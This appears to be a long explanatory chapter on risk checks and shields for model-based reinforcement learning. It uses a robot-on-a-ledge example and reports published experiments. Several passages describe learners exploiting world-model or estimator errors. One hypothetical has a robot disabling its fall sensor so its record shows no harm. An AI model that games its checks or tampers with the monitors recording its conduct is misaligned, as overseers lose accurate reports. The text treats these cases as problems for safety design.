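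A low training loss does not guarantee safety, because the loss is an average over recorded experience, while the theorem about rollouts needs a limit on the model's error in every state. The latent state may also omit something important. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, describe a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. If the robot's latent state loses the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path even if it has learned well how the robot moves. They also point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a detail that matters for safety.

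### Comparing predicted and observed violations

The designer can test the model directly by comparing its predictions with what happens. For each proposed action, the designer records the risk estimate and whether an unsafe state follows within H steps, then groups actions with similar estimates. If the estimates in a group average 3%, about 3% of its outcomes should be unsafe. Wang and colleagues regard this kind of evidence as the main link between a model's accuracy and the learner's behaviour, because a low average prediction error does not show that the decisions are safe.

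The comparison is valid only if the learner behaves as it does in the rollouts. AMBS leaves later checks out of its rollouts, so observing fewer violations than predicted may mean only that the backup policy prevented some. To test the model itself, the designer could switch off the check and let the robot walk while attached to its safety line. The designer should also count each walk only once, because ten checks along the ledge can all precede the same fall and so are not ten independent results.

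Large errors in the model risk take far fewer walks to detect than small ones. If the model risk is zero and the true risk is 3.9%, 75 walks have a 95% chance of including a fall, and a single fall is enough to disprove the model risk. If the model risk is 3.0% instead, the designer needs about 2,600 walks, including about 100 falls, for an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. Few operators could collect that much evidence without a safety line.

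The check also biases the comparison by deciding which actions to allow. If many robots each take 250 practice steps and use a tolerance of 5%, those that slip at most once walk the ledge, and the rest take the slow route. Among the robots that walk the ledge, the average model risk is 2.0%, but 3.9% of their walks end in a fall. They fall about twice as often as predicted, even though the estimated slip probabilities are correct on average across all the robots. The robots whose models overstate the risk never walk the ledge, so the comparison doesn't reveal their error unless the designer occasionally tests rejected actions in a protected setting.

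### Dangers missing from the model

The model understates the risk of a hazard that the learner has never encountered. Comparing predicted and observed violation rates reveals this error when violations occur among actions whose predicted risk is close to zero. The comparison works for the ledge but not for very rare dangers. If something goes wrong on 1 walk in 10,000, both rates can stay at zero for thousands of walks, so the comparison shows no error.

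The learner can also have seen a danger and still be wrong about where it is. Many models make similar predictions for nearby states, which causes errors where the risk changes sharply. Suppose part of the workshop floor is dry, with no risk of slipping, and the rest is oily, with an 8% chance of a slip per step. A smooth model might predict about 4% on both sides of the boundary, which is too high for the last dry step and too low for the first oily one.

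If the robot takes equally many steps on each side, the predicted and observed rates both average 4%, so only comparing them by location reveals the error. The robot may stop well short of the oil because the check overestimates the risk on the dry side, but once the robot is on the oil, the check still underestimates the risk of every step near the boundary.

### Errors that grow along a rollout

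Small errors in each step can add up to a wrong outcome. Suppose a robot starts 15 centimetres from an edge, and a crooked wheel pulls it 2 centimetres closer on every step, but the model has learned a pull of only 1 centimetre. The real robot falls on the eighth step, while the simulated one finishes all ten steps with 5 centimetres to spare. An error of 1 centimetre per step therefore makes the estimated risk zero when the true risk is 100%. If the real pull were 1 centimetre and the model had learned 2, it would predict a fall that never happens.

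Compounding errors can make the estimated risk too high or too low. The designer can detect them by comparing predictions with outcomes at several horizons. For example, the model may correctly predict that a robot will not fall within five steps but be wrong about whether it falls within ten. A test of single-step predictions would miss this, because it would show an error of only 1 centimetre, which looks harmless.

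Total variation distance is a poor measure of errors in predicted position. If the movement is deterministic and the predicted and real positions always differ after the first step, the distance is 1, its maximum, whether the model is wrong by a centimetre or a kilometre. The bound on the risk is then 100 percentage points, which gives the designer no information.

In longer rollouts, the simulated robot may also reach a combination of position and speed that no real robot reached during training. The model's next prediction then starts from this doubtful state, with no data to support it, so the rollout may end in a false alarm or a false escape.

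### Policies that exploit the model

The task policy in AMBS learns entirely from simulated experience. If the model omits a danger on a fast route, training rewards the policy for taking that route. This requires no deliberate search for errors, because any training method that selects for better predicted results will also select for results that are better only in the model. Wang and colleagues write that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

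Suppose the robot has practised ten equally dangerous variants of the ledge route for 250 steps each. There is a 99% chance that it never slipped on at least one of them, and the model risk of that variant is zero. If the robot chooses that variant, simulating it again does not correct the estimate, because the new rollouts come from the same model.

The backup policy may also learn to retreat to places where the model predicts no danger only because the learner has rarely been there. In RECREG, a retreat that is safe only in the model also makes the proposed action look safe.

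*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* presents a second version of the simulation lemma, which separates error due to the model's inaccuracy on the recorded data from error due to the difference between the current policy and the policy that collected the data. For example, suppose an old policy spent 99% of its steps far from the ledge and 1% beside it. After 10,000 steps, the learner has only 100 steps of experience beside the ledge, and there is a 67% chance that these include no slip. If they include none, the model's average error per step is 0.00004 under the old policy. Under a new policy that always walks beside the ledge, the same model's average error is 0.004, which is 100 times as large.

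This error almost always understates the risk. After the policy changes, tests on the old recordings still look good, but observed violations rise above the predicted rate. The designer therefore has to compare the predicted and observed rates again after policy updates, using new data from the current policy.

### Wrong labels and changed surroundings

Wrong safety labels can raise or lower the estimate. If the labelling network misses 30% of falls, a true risk of 3.9% is estimated at about 2.8%. False alarms raise the estimate, and longer rollouts make them more likely. If each safe state in a simplified version of AMBS has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being labelled unsafe, a harmless action has an apparent risk of 1.5% over 15 steps. That action passes the check only about 23% of the time, because the check allows at most 5 unsafe rollouts out of 512.

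A comparison with correctly labelled outcomes reveals both mistakes. The designer can separate them from errors in predicted movement by applying the labelling network to real states whose labels are known. These tests fail if the designer's own labels are wrong. If nobody has marked collisions with parked bicycles as unsafe, neither the predicted nor the recorded violations include them, and the two rates can match exactly. Wang and colleagues similarly say that a well-calibrated predictor does not correct a wrongly specified cost.

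The surroundings can also change after the model has learned them. Suppose the robot has recorded 4 slips in 1,000 steps, which happens to match the true probability of a slip. An oil spill then raises that probability to 0.02 per step. The true risk of the route rises to 18.3%, but the model risk is still 3.9%. After another 200 steps with 4 more slips, the table contains 8 slips in 1,200 steps, and the model risk has risen only to 6.5%. If someone roughened the ledge instead, making slips less likely, the model would overstate the risk for just as long.

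A comparison over the robot's whole history hides the change because the old outcomes outnumber the new ones. Sorting the outcomes by date shows good agreement followed by a sudden gap. The learner could then build its model from only the last 200 steps, which would give the correct 18.3% in this example. But on the original dry ledge, a 200-step window has a 45% chance of containing no slips, and the model risk would then be zero.

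## Making the estimate reflect doubt about the model

If the robot takes 250 practice steps without slipping, a table of counts gives an estimated risk of zero for the ledge. The robot can improve this estimate by keeping every model that fits its record and comparing the risks they predict.

### Chance and ignorance

Even a robot that knew the slip probability exactly couldn't predict whether its next walk would end in a fall. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty, and the robot's ignorance of the slip probability is called epistemic uncertainty.

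Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about the slip probability by giving every possible value a weight. The weights before any practice form the prior. Each observation multiplies a value's weight by the probability of that observation if the value were correct. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives the posterior. With a uniform prior, all slip probabilities from 0 to 1 start with equal weight. After 250 steps without a slip, a slip probability of 0.004 has 37% as much weight as a slip probability of 0, and 0.02 has less than 1% as much.

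To simulate both kinds of uncertainty, the robot nests one simulation inside another:

1. Draw a slip probability at random from the posterior.
2. Run m rollouts with that probability and record the share that end in a fall.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 for many draws, and look at how the recorded risks are spread.

On the ledge, half of the drawn models have a risk below 2.7%, and a tenth have a risk above 8.8%. We can calculate the average exactly. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next step is clean after n clean steps is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability of ten more clean steps after 250 clean steps is therefore 251/252 × 252/253 × ⋯ × 260/261 = 251/261, so the average risk is 10/261, or 3.8%.

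Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty with the law of total variance. The total variance of the return is the variance of its expected value across models plus the average variance within a model. If we score a fall as 1 and a safe walk as 0, doubt about the model accounts for only about 4% of the variance of one walk on the ledge. This doubt is still important, because the ledge could be either almost harmless or twice as dangerous as the tolerance allows.

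If the robot needs only the average risk, it should run one rollout in each of many models. An upper limit on the risk requires many rollouts per model, because sampling error widens the spread of the recorded risks. With 100 rollouts per model, their standard deviation is 4.1 percentage points instead of the correct 3.7. In worlds with fewer than 1,000 states and long horizons, Valdettaro and Faisal found it more efficient to draw the models at random but solve each one exactly instead of running rollouts.

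### The average or an upper limit

Suppose the tolerance is 5%, with no margin. The robot would accept the ledge based on the average risk of 3.8%, but reject it based on the 90% upper limit of 8.8%. The true risk is 3.9%, so using the upper limit would make the robot reject an acceptable route. At a tolerance of 2%, the robot would reject the ledge based on either figure, but would have accepted it based on the table of counts.

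Using the average means treating ignorance as chance. This is reasonable for a single walk, because a fall is equally bad whether it came from ignorance or chance, but less so when many walks depend on the same unknown. Suppose 100 robots cross this ledge. There is a 7% chance that each robot's risk of falling is above 10%, in which case the operator should expect more than ten falls. If the robots had independent risks of 3.8%, ten or more falls would happen less than 1% of the time.

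Using the upper limit means waiting until 90% of the posterior weight is below the tolerance. The designer has to choose that percentage, and the choice greatly affects the limit, which is 11.2% at the 95% level and 16.8% at the 99% level. The chosen percentage is also a degree of belief. It would be correct on average over many ledges whose slip probabilities varied as the prior assumes, but it is not guaranteed for any particular ledge.

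### How much the prior decides

A uniform prior has the same effect as adding one invented slip and one invented safe step to the record. A robot with 1 real slip in 250 steps, which matches the true rate, then estimates an average risk of 7.5% and rejects the ledge at a tolerance of 5%. Other priors give very different results, even for a record with no slips.

| Prior, followed by 250 clean steps | Average risk | 90% upper limit |
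|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| Half an invented slip and half an invented safe step | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Records from a similar ledge, with 4 slips in 1,000 steps | 3.1% | 5.2% |
| One invented visit to each of 50 possible next squares, 10 of them over the edge | 28% | 38% |
| Uniform, but separate for each of ten squares along the ledge, with 25 steps on each | 31% | 42% |

The second prior is a standard way to express having no prior knowledge, yet the robot would be allowed to walk if we compared its average risk with a tolerance of 2%. The last two rows also come from priors that look neutral. Valdettaro and Faisal warn that a flat prior over many outcomes can give too much probability to unobserved ones. One remedy is to make each invented count smaller when there are more possible outcomes. If the 50 squares share two invented visits, the average risk drops from 28% to 1.5%.

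The result in the last row has a different cause. If the robot learns about each square separately, it learns nothing about the next square from safe steps on this one, and the prior adds an invented slip to every square. A designer who knows that the ledge has the same surface throughout should pool the data from all the squares, but if one square is oily, pooling would hide its higher risk.

With enough data, the first three priors lead to nearly the same risk estimate. After 10,000 steps with 40 slips, the average risks under the first two differ by about 0.05 percentage points. Safety checks have to work long before that, when the estimate still depends heavily on the prior.

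### Transition counts and Cantelli's bound

The Dirichlet distribution extends these invented counts to any number of next states. The learner starts with a count for each possible transition and adds 1 whenever that transition occurs. The mean probability of a transition is its count divided by the total count for that state and action.

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* uses these counts in a method called RCRL. For each action, RCRL first calculates the risk over the next few steps from the mean transition probabilities. It then calculates how much a small change in each probability would change this risk, and combines these sensitivities with the variances and covariances of the Dirichlet distributions to approximate the variance of the risk without sampling. The approximation treats the risk as a linear function of the probabilities, so it is most accurate when the remaining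 doubt about them is small.

To turn the mean and variance into an upper limit, RCRL uses Cantelli's inequality. With probability at least C, the risk is no higher than

mean + √(variance × C/(1 − C)).

On the ledge, the mean is 3.8% and the standard deviation is 3.7 points. At C = 0.9, the square root of C/(1 − C) is 3, so Cantelli's inequality puts the limit three standard deviations above the mean, at about 15%. This is higher than the exact 90% limit of 8.8% because the inequality has to hold for every distribution with this mean and variance.

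The learner may take any action whose limit is below the tolerance. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest mean risk. RCRL lowers C as the learner visits a state more often, so that it gradually tries actions it is less sure about. At C = 0.5, the limit for the ledge is 7.5%, and it falls below a 5% tolerance once C is below about 0.09. But because C depends on visits to the state rather than experience with the action, a robot that often stands at the start of the ledge and turns away would eventually accept the ledge without having learned anything more about it.

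The main experiment used a grid of 20 by 20 squares with a narrow, slippery bridge. Each move went in the chosen direction 96% of the time and in a random other direction otherwise. The learner could see unsafe squares up to two steps away and estimated its risk over the next two steps. The strong prior was built from the true transition probabilities, the weak prior gave the intended direction 12 counts and every other outcome one, and the flat prior gave every outcome one count. The table shows averages over ten runs. Q-learning, the comparison method, learns without a model and received a penalty for entering unsafe squares.

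| Method and tolerance | Episodes | Crossings | Entries into unsafe squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Flat prior, 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak prior, 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Strong prior, 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Strong prior, 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

The weak prior was safer than the strong, accurate one at the same tolerance. When the learner stood beside an unsafe square and moved away, its estimated chance of slipping into that square was 1% with the strong prior, which was correct, and 6.25% with the weak prior. Learners with the weak prior therefore stayed one square farther away. Their safety was due as much to luck as to caution. When they could also move diagonally, learners with the weak prior at the same tolerance made only 17.6 crossings and entered unsafe squares 14.5 times.

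The flat prior at a 1% tolerance failed for another reason. Every action near danger looked too risky, so the learner picked one at random. If that action turned out harmless, it became the safest known action, and the learner repeated it on every later visit. In one run, the learner kept choosing to stay on a square near the danger until it slipped off.

In a second test, on a small version of *Pacman*, a single learner with a flat prior and a 33% tolerance reached a 75% success rate after 311 episodes and 77 failures when it looked two steps ahead. When it looked three steps ahead, it reached that rate after 275 episodes and 68 failures. Q-learning never won in 1,500 episodes. The longer horizon may have helped simply because it raised every risk estimate, which has much the same effect as lowering the tolerance.

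### Gaussian processes with a way back

For continuous quantities, the recovery-based shield by Goodall and Belardinelli uses Gaussian processes instead of counts. It also needs a backup controller and an invariant set, a region of states in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely.

When the learner proposes an action, the shield checks whether the controller could still bring the system back:

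1. Start with a bell curve around the measured state, as wide as the sensor noise.
2. Predict the bell curve after the proposed action, and then after each of up to N steps under the backup controller.
3. Draw an ellipsoid around each predicted mean, wide enough to cover all but a small part of the bell curve.
4. Allow the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise, use the backup controller.

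In step 2, the shield replaces the distribution of future states at every time step with the bell curve that has the same mean and covariance, because the true distribution is usually not a bell curve. This avoids sampling, and a stricter tolerance requires only a wider ellipsoid. In a timing test with a 100-step horizon, the calculation took 6.5 seconds, while a check with 5,000 approximate samples took 116 seconds.

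The guarantee relies on a way back always existing. The system starts in the invariant set. After that, either the proposed action passes, which confirms a new way back, or the controller continues along the one already confirmed. Each confirmation has a small probability of being wrong, and if these probabilities add up to ε, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The published tolerance is 1 in 100,000 per step, but the bound of 98% for a 200-step run matches 1 in 10,000, as does the figure of 46,000 samples that Goodall and Belardinelli say a sampling method would need for each check. At 1 in 100,000, their formula gives about 460,000 samples, which strengthens their case against sampling.

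The ellipsoids are smaller than the guarantee requires, because their width comes from a one-dimensional bell curve. With four state variables and a tolerance of 0.01%, each ellipsoid leaves out about 0.8% of the distribution. The chance of crossing any single flat boundary is still at most 0.01%, but a check covers several boundaries over many steps, and these chances can add up.

The theorem also assumes that the dynamics are smooth, that the Gaussian processes are well calibrated, and that the distributions are close enough to bell curves. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the last assumption with 5,000 samples at each step. The cart-and-pole task mostly passed, but the tasks with obstacles failed at 13 of about 20 steps. With so many samples, a test can detect harmless deviations, but a tolerance of 0.01% depends on the far tails of the distribution, where small deviations matter most.

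In all ten tasks, the shielded learner had a measured safety probability of 1.000 at the end of training, averaged over five runs. In seven of them, it had or shared the highest return among equally safe methods. In one obstacle task, its return was 22.9, compared with 34.2 for a method that limits only the expected cost, but that method's safety probability was zero. The shield allowed violations early in training, before the Gaussian processes were well calibrated, and the algorithm doesn't test for calibration before it starts.

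The hardest task was a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. The robot stayed upright and collected the full 1,000 points for survival, but the shield overrode every one of the learned policy's actions because the robot's invariant set was too small. Goodall and Belardinelli call finding larger sets an open challenge.

The method is also poorly suited to the ledge, because a slip is a sudden jump, which a bell curve describes badly. 250 steps without a slip would produce a narrow curve around normal walking. The method works better for gradual dangers, such as the crooked wheel that pulls the robot towards the edge.

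### Ensembles of neural networks

An ensemble replaces the posterior with a handful of networks. In each rollout, the learner can use one network throughout or pick a new one at every step, and this choice can greatly change the risk estimate.

Suppose the robot starts 15 centimetres from the edge and each rollout lasts ten steps. Half of the networks predict that its wheel pulls it 2 centimetres closer to the edge at each step, and the other half predict no pull. If each rollout uses a single network throughout, the robot falls on the eighth step in half of the rollouts, so the estimated risk is 50%. If the learner instead picks a network at random at each step, the robot falls only when at least eight of the ten steps use a network that predicts a pull, and the estimated risk drops to 5.5%.

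Keeping one network throughout a rollout is correct if the wheel is either crooked or straight and the robot doesn't know which. Switching networks during the rollout treats the pull as something that comes and goes at random, which is correct if it does, but if the pull is constant, the errors wrongly average out. The Gaussian-process shield has the same problem, because it treats the model's errors at different steps as independent. If the uncertainty about a constant pull is half a centimetre per step, the uncertainty about the robot's position after ten steps should be 5 centimetres, but the shield's method gives only about 1.6.

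Switching networks during a rollout hides their disagreement, even when it barely changes the average risk. If four networks predict no slips and the fifth predicts a slip probability of 0.02, the average risk is 3.7% with one network per rollout and 3.9% with switching. Only using one network per rollout shows that the fifth network's risk estimate is 18%.

Networks can also agree and be wrong. A common way to make them differ is to train each one on a random resample of the record. But if the record is 250 steps without a slip, every resample also has no slips, so all the networks can learn that slips never happen and agree only because the record contains none. Networks with the same design also tend to fill gaps in the same way. If none of them receives the floor's temperature as an input, they will all miss the effect of ice.

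A small ensemble can underestimate the risk even without these shared errors. If five networks were independent draws from the posterior for the ledge, there would be a 10% chance that all five estimates fell below the true risk of 3.9%. The highest estimate in the ensemble is therefore not a safe upper limit. Agreement between the networks is more informative if they disagree on test data from places they were not trained on, because this shows that their disagreement can reveal a lack of data.

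### The worst plausible model

A more cautious approach is to use the highest risk among all the models that are consistent with the data. After 250 clean steps, the worst-case risk is the 11.3% calculated earlier at 95% confidence. This method does not need a prior, but the designer has to decide which models are plausible.

The worst-case risk depends on the shape of the set as well as its size. Suppose the robot again learns about ten squares separately, with 25 clean steps on each. At 95% confidence, each square could have a slip probability of up to 11.3%. If all ten are at this limit, the route has a risk of 70%. But such a ledge would produce 250 clean steps only about once in 10 trillion attempts. If the designer instead requires the whole combination to give the record a probability of at least 5%, the worst-case risk falls to 11.3%. Separate limits are popular because they let the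 learner find the worst case by working backward one state at a time, but that worst case puts every state at its limit at once.

Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, object that focusing only on the worst case often makes policies too conservative. They instead use two risk measures, an inner one for chance and an outer one for doubt about the model. Their example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but doesn't know the income distribution exactly. The inner measure is that group's average income under one possible distribution. The outer measure averages this result over the worse half of the distributions the policymaker considers possible.

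For the ledge, the inner measure can be the probability of a fall under each model, and the outer measure can be the average of those probabilities over the most dangerous models. The average is 3.8% over all models, 6.5% over the worst half, and 12.3% over the worst tenth. By changing the share of models included, a designer can choose how cautious to be about not knowing which model is right, without changing how the check treats chance. Choosing that share is still a judgement, like choosing the tolerance.

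### Harm under cautious hypotheses

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same idea to AI systems in general. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is true, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the correct member predicts. But because the correct member is on the committee, the highest probability of harm that any member predicts can't be lower than the true probability. In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so they use the posterior to decide which theories to consider.

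Their simpler theorem applies when the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. It concerns the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, the probability of harm this theory predicts is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

The other theorem also covers a learner whose actions affect what it observes. It uses the following procedure:

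1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Use the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this limit holds for all actions at all times simultaneously. The proof shows that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior does not increase on average. The probability that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior probability is therefore at most δ, and the true theory remains in the set as long as the posterior stays above that threshold.

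Suppose the robot considers only three theories, with slip probabilities of 0, 0.004 and 0.02 per step, and starts by giving them equal weight. After 250 clean steps, the theories' posteriors are 72.8%, 26.7% and 0.5%, and their ten-step risks are 0%, 3.9% and 18.3%. The average risk is only 1.1%. The simpler theorem selects the middle theory and gives a limit of 3.9%. For 95% confidence, the other theorem requires α to be just below 1.7%, which excludes the most dangerous theory and also gives a limit of 3.9%. For 99% confidence, α has to be below 0.33%, so the most dangerous theory stays in and the limit rises to 18.3%.

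All of this depends on the true theory being on the list. If the real slip probability were 0.008, more data would increasingly favour 0.004, the closest match. The limit would settle at 3.9%, although the true risk would be 7.7%.

Bengio and colleagues tested both versions on a game with ten possible actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. An action's average reward is the number of its features that also appear in a hidden list. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. The learner has up to 25 turns and considers all 1,024 possible lists. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

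With a small α, the check rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a check that averages over the theories, and was sometimes worse in both reward and safety. With 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem requires α below 0.00005 for 95% confidence. At large values of α, the check usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of an explosion. Even a check given the true list did badly at a tolerance of 10% per turn, since 25 turns at that risk end in an explosion 93% of the time.

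The proposal is still far from a working safeguard, and Bengio and colleagues list the obstacles. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a realistic world, and searching for the most cautious plausible theory before every action is even harder. A complete theory of the world may be too large to handle. If neural networks estimate these quantities, their errors could make the bound invalid, and a learner might find actions that exploit those errors. The designer also has to translate a description of harm in ordinary language into an event that can be assigned a probability.

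The record of harm can also differ from the harm itself. Suppose one theory predicts falls and another predicts what the fall sensor reports. While the sensor works, no data can distinguish them. If the robot disables the sensor and then falls, the record will show no fall, which will favour the theory about reports. Until then, a small enough α is likely to keep both theories in the set. If disabling the sensor also counts as harm under the theory about falls, the check can reject that action before the robot first takes it.

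### Whether caution prevents learning

A robot that rejects the ledge collects no new data there, and a more cautious estimate makes it reject the ledge more often. If the tolerance is 5%, the 90% upper limit of 8.8% would keep the robot away indefinitely.

Another 198 steps without a slip would bring the limit down to 5%, but with a true slip probability of 0.004, the robot has less than an even chance of completing them. If slips occur at their true rate, it will need about 7,400 steps, including about 30 slips, to show that a true risk of 3.9% is below 5%. This takes only time if the robot is on a safety line, but without one it would have to fall repeatedly during the test.

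*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* accepts part of the objection. Its extended version concludes that the learner may never explore every state, because any guarantee of safety during learning requires avoiding actions that seem too dangerous. This also weakens the method's theory, because the proof that the risk estimates become accurate assumes that the learner tries every reachable action infinitely often.

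The robot can also explore in smaller steps. If it can step back onto the slow route after one step, that step has an average risk of 0.4% and a 90% upper limit of 0.9%, which would pass a 1% tolerance. Every such step adds to the record, but the risk accumulates, and over 198 steps the robot would have a 55% chance of slipping at least once. With small steps, the designer can use a run budget to limit the risk taken to gain information, but cannot eliminate it.

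Bengio and colleagues suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Data from other robots or from a protected test site could also work if the conditions are similar enough. But the robot would learn nothing about the ledge from a mentor who always takes the slow route.

Recklessness can also prevent learning. In the bridge experiment, Q-learning entered unsafe squares so often at first that it rarely reached the bridge, and episodes that ended this way taught it nothing about what lay beyond those squares. It needed 300 to 1,500 episodes to find a nearly optimal policy and sometimes never found one, while the cautious learners with suitable settings needed 150 to 300.

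The more the robot loses by avoiding the fast route, the more worthwhile it is to resolve the remaining doubt. If one fall would cancel the savings from 20 trips on the fast route, a robot that makes only a few trips loses little by never learning the true risk. For a fleet that makes thousands of trips, a few days of practice on a safety line would probably be worthwhile.

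## What experiments show about safety and performance

Researchers test risk checks mainly in video games and robot simulations, where a learner can fail thousands of times without doing harm. In these tests, a check usually reduces violations, by anywhere from 20% to almost 100%. Its effect on reward depends mostly on whether safe behaviour also earns reward.

### Atari games

In their 2023 experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on five Atari games for 10 million interactions each. They compared AMBS with plain DreamerV3, the system it extends, and with LAG, a version of DreamerV3 that penalises violations and adjusts the penalty during training. They also included IQN and Rainbow, two agents that learn without a model and ignore the safety labels. They ran each agent only once per game because their computing resources were limited. The table shows the total violations during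 training, with the best episode score in brackets.

| Game | DreamerV3 | AMBS | LAG | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 (14,738) | 12,638 (44,467) | 16,802 (19,832) | 24,462 (9,959) | 24,019 (9,632) |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 (24) | 66,248 (24) | 359,018 (24) | 188,363 (24) | did not converge |
| *Enduro* | 167,933 (2,369) | 132,147 (2,367) | 174,217 (2,365) | 129,012 (2,375) | 108,000 (2,383) |
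| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 (97,000) | 10,936 (117,200) | 567,559 (97,200) | 284,909 (51,600) | 612,762 (59,500) |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 (4,860) | 40,147 (145,550) | 64,679 (1,940) | 53,516 (34,150) | 67,101 (1,900) |

Compared with plain DreamerV3, AMBS reduced violations by 97% in *Kung-Fu Master* but by only 21% in *Enduro*. Its best score was higher in three games, the same in *Double Dunk*, and two points lower in *Enduro*.

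The safety rules did not lower the scores, probably because they mostly forbid things that a good player would avoid anyway. In *Kung-Fu Master*, the player must not lose energy or a life. In *Seaquest*, the submarine must not run out of oxygen, take a hit, or surface without a diver. An agent that survives longer has more time to score and sees later parts of the game. Goodall and Belardinelli give this alignment of safety and reward as the likely reason for the high scores, but warn that it might not always hold.

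AMBS also had more information than plain DreamerV3 because it received safety labels. Agents got no other signal about lost lives, and the labels covered them only when a safety rule mentioned them. LAG received the same labels and did worse, but it was a weak baseline. It used default settings for a different benchmark, and its limit on the expected discounted cost was about 9, where each violation adds 10. With a discount factor of 0.997, an agent can meet that limit with one violation every 370 interactions, or about 27,000 in a run. Plain DreamerV3 had fewer than that in *Assault*, so the limit did little to make LAG reduce its violations.

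With only one run each, we can't tell how much of a difference is due to luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a 39-fold reduction in *Kung-Fu Master*, but it could account for much of the reduction in *Enduro*. The best score is the highest of many episodes, so it is a poor measure of typical play.

### Why many violations remain

Even with AMBS, the car in *Enduro* crashed once every 76 interactions on average, or about every five seconds of play. If every stretch of 30 steps had a 10% risk of a violation, which is the nominal tolerance, and violations were evenly spread, there would be about 35,000 over 10 million interactions. *Seaquest*, *Double Dunk* and *Enduro* all had more. At a 1% risk, which is roughly the threshold that the AMBS settings produce in practice, there would be about 3,350, and all five games had more than that.

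One cause is early training, when AMBS has to learn its world model, cost predictor, safety critics and backup policy from scratch. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees at this stage and suggest starting from recorded or expert data instead. The tolerance also doesn't limit the risk of the backup policy, which may be as unskilled as the task policy at first.

At each step, the games' emulator also has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of taking the chosen one, so when the check replaces a dangerous action, the replacement can come a step late a quarter of the time. A single lapse may also count several times. If a *Double Dunk* player stays out of bounds for 20 steps, that may count as 20 violations, which would help explain why plain DreamerV3 was in violation on almost 9% of its steps.

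*Enduro* remains puzzling because both agents without a model crashed less often than AMBS. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that DreamerV3 may suit this game less well. The agents also had little incentive to avoid crashes, since LAG crashed 61% more often than Rainbow but their best scores differed by less than 1%.

### Rescues and learning speed

Safety and reward also align in *Pac-Man*, where the player collects dots and must avoid ghosts. In 2019, Jansen and colleagues tested their probabilistic shield in this game. The shield calculates exact risks, here over ten steps, instead of estimating them from rollouts. The player earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point for each step and 500 for being caught. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

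| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% | 61 minutes |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the score but produced no wins. The player loses 500 points when caught, so the average scores imply that it collected about 840 points with the shield and 370 without it before being caught. With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to stop them from slowly surrounding the player.

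Jansen and colleagues conclude that the shield also makes learning much faster, because the game restarts less often. The averages support this only partly, because a shield that steers the player away from ghosts would raise the score even of a player who learned nothing. The learner also saw only the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. It could not have learned to plan ten steps ahead, however long it trained, so some of the improvement comes from the shield's lookahead rather than from faster learning.

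### When the task policy and the check disagree

Safety Gym is a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a small vehicle earns 1 point for each goal it reaches. The vehicle must stay out of hazard zones, but entering one doesn't reduce its reward, so the quickest route often leads through a hazard. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) say that the original AMBS work implicitly assumed that the highest-scoring policy was safe, which is not true in Safety Gym.

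When they applied AMBS to these tasks unchanged, the returns varied widely. They hypothesize that the task policy and the check work against each other. The task policy drives towards the hazard, the check rejects the action, and the backup policy brakes. At the next step, the task policy selects the same action again, so the vehicle stays out of the hazard but never takes the safe route around it.

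The task policy doesn't learn from these rejections because AMBS trains it in simulated futures where it acts alone, and the check intervenes only in the real task. On the ledge, the robot would keep simulating quick crossings with good rewards, no matter how often the check had stopped it at the start.

Goodall and Belardinelli therefore tried three ways of giving the task policy information about safety:

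- The penalty critic (PENL) subtracts the expected future cost of violations from the return that the policy tries to increase.
- The probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG) uses the same kind of penalty and also gives less weight to the rewards of actions that make things harder for the backup policy. With a cost of 10 per violation, an action that raises the expected number of later violations by 0.1 keeps 37% of its weight. One that raises it by 0.5 keeps less than 1%.
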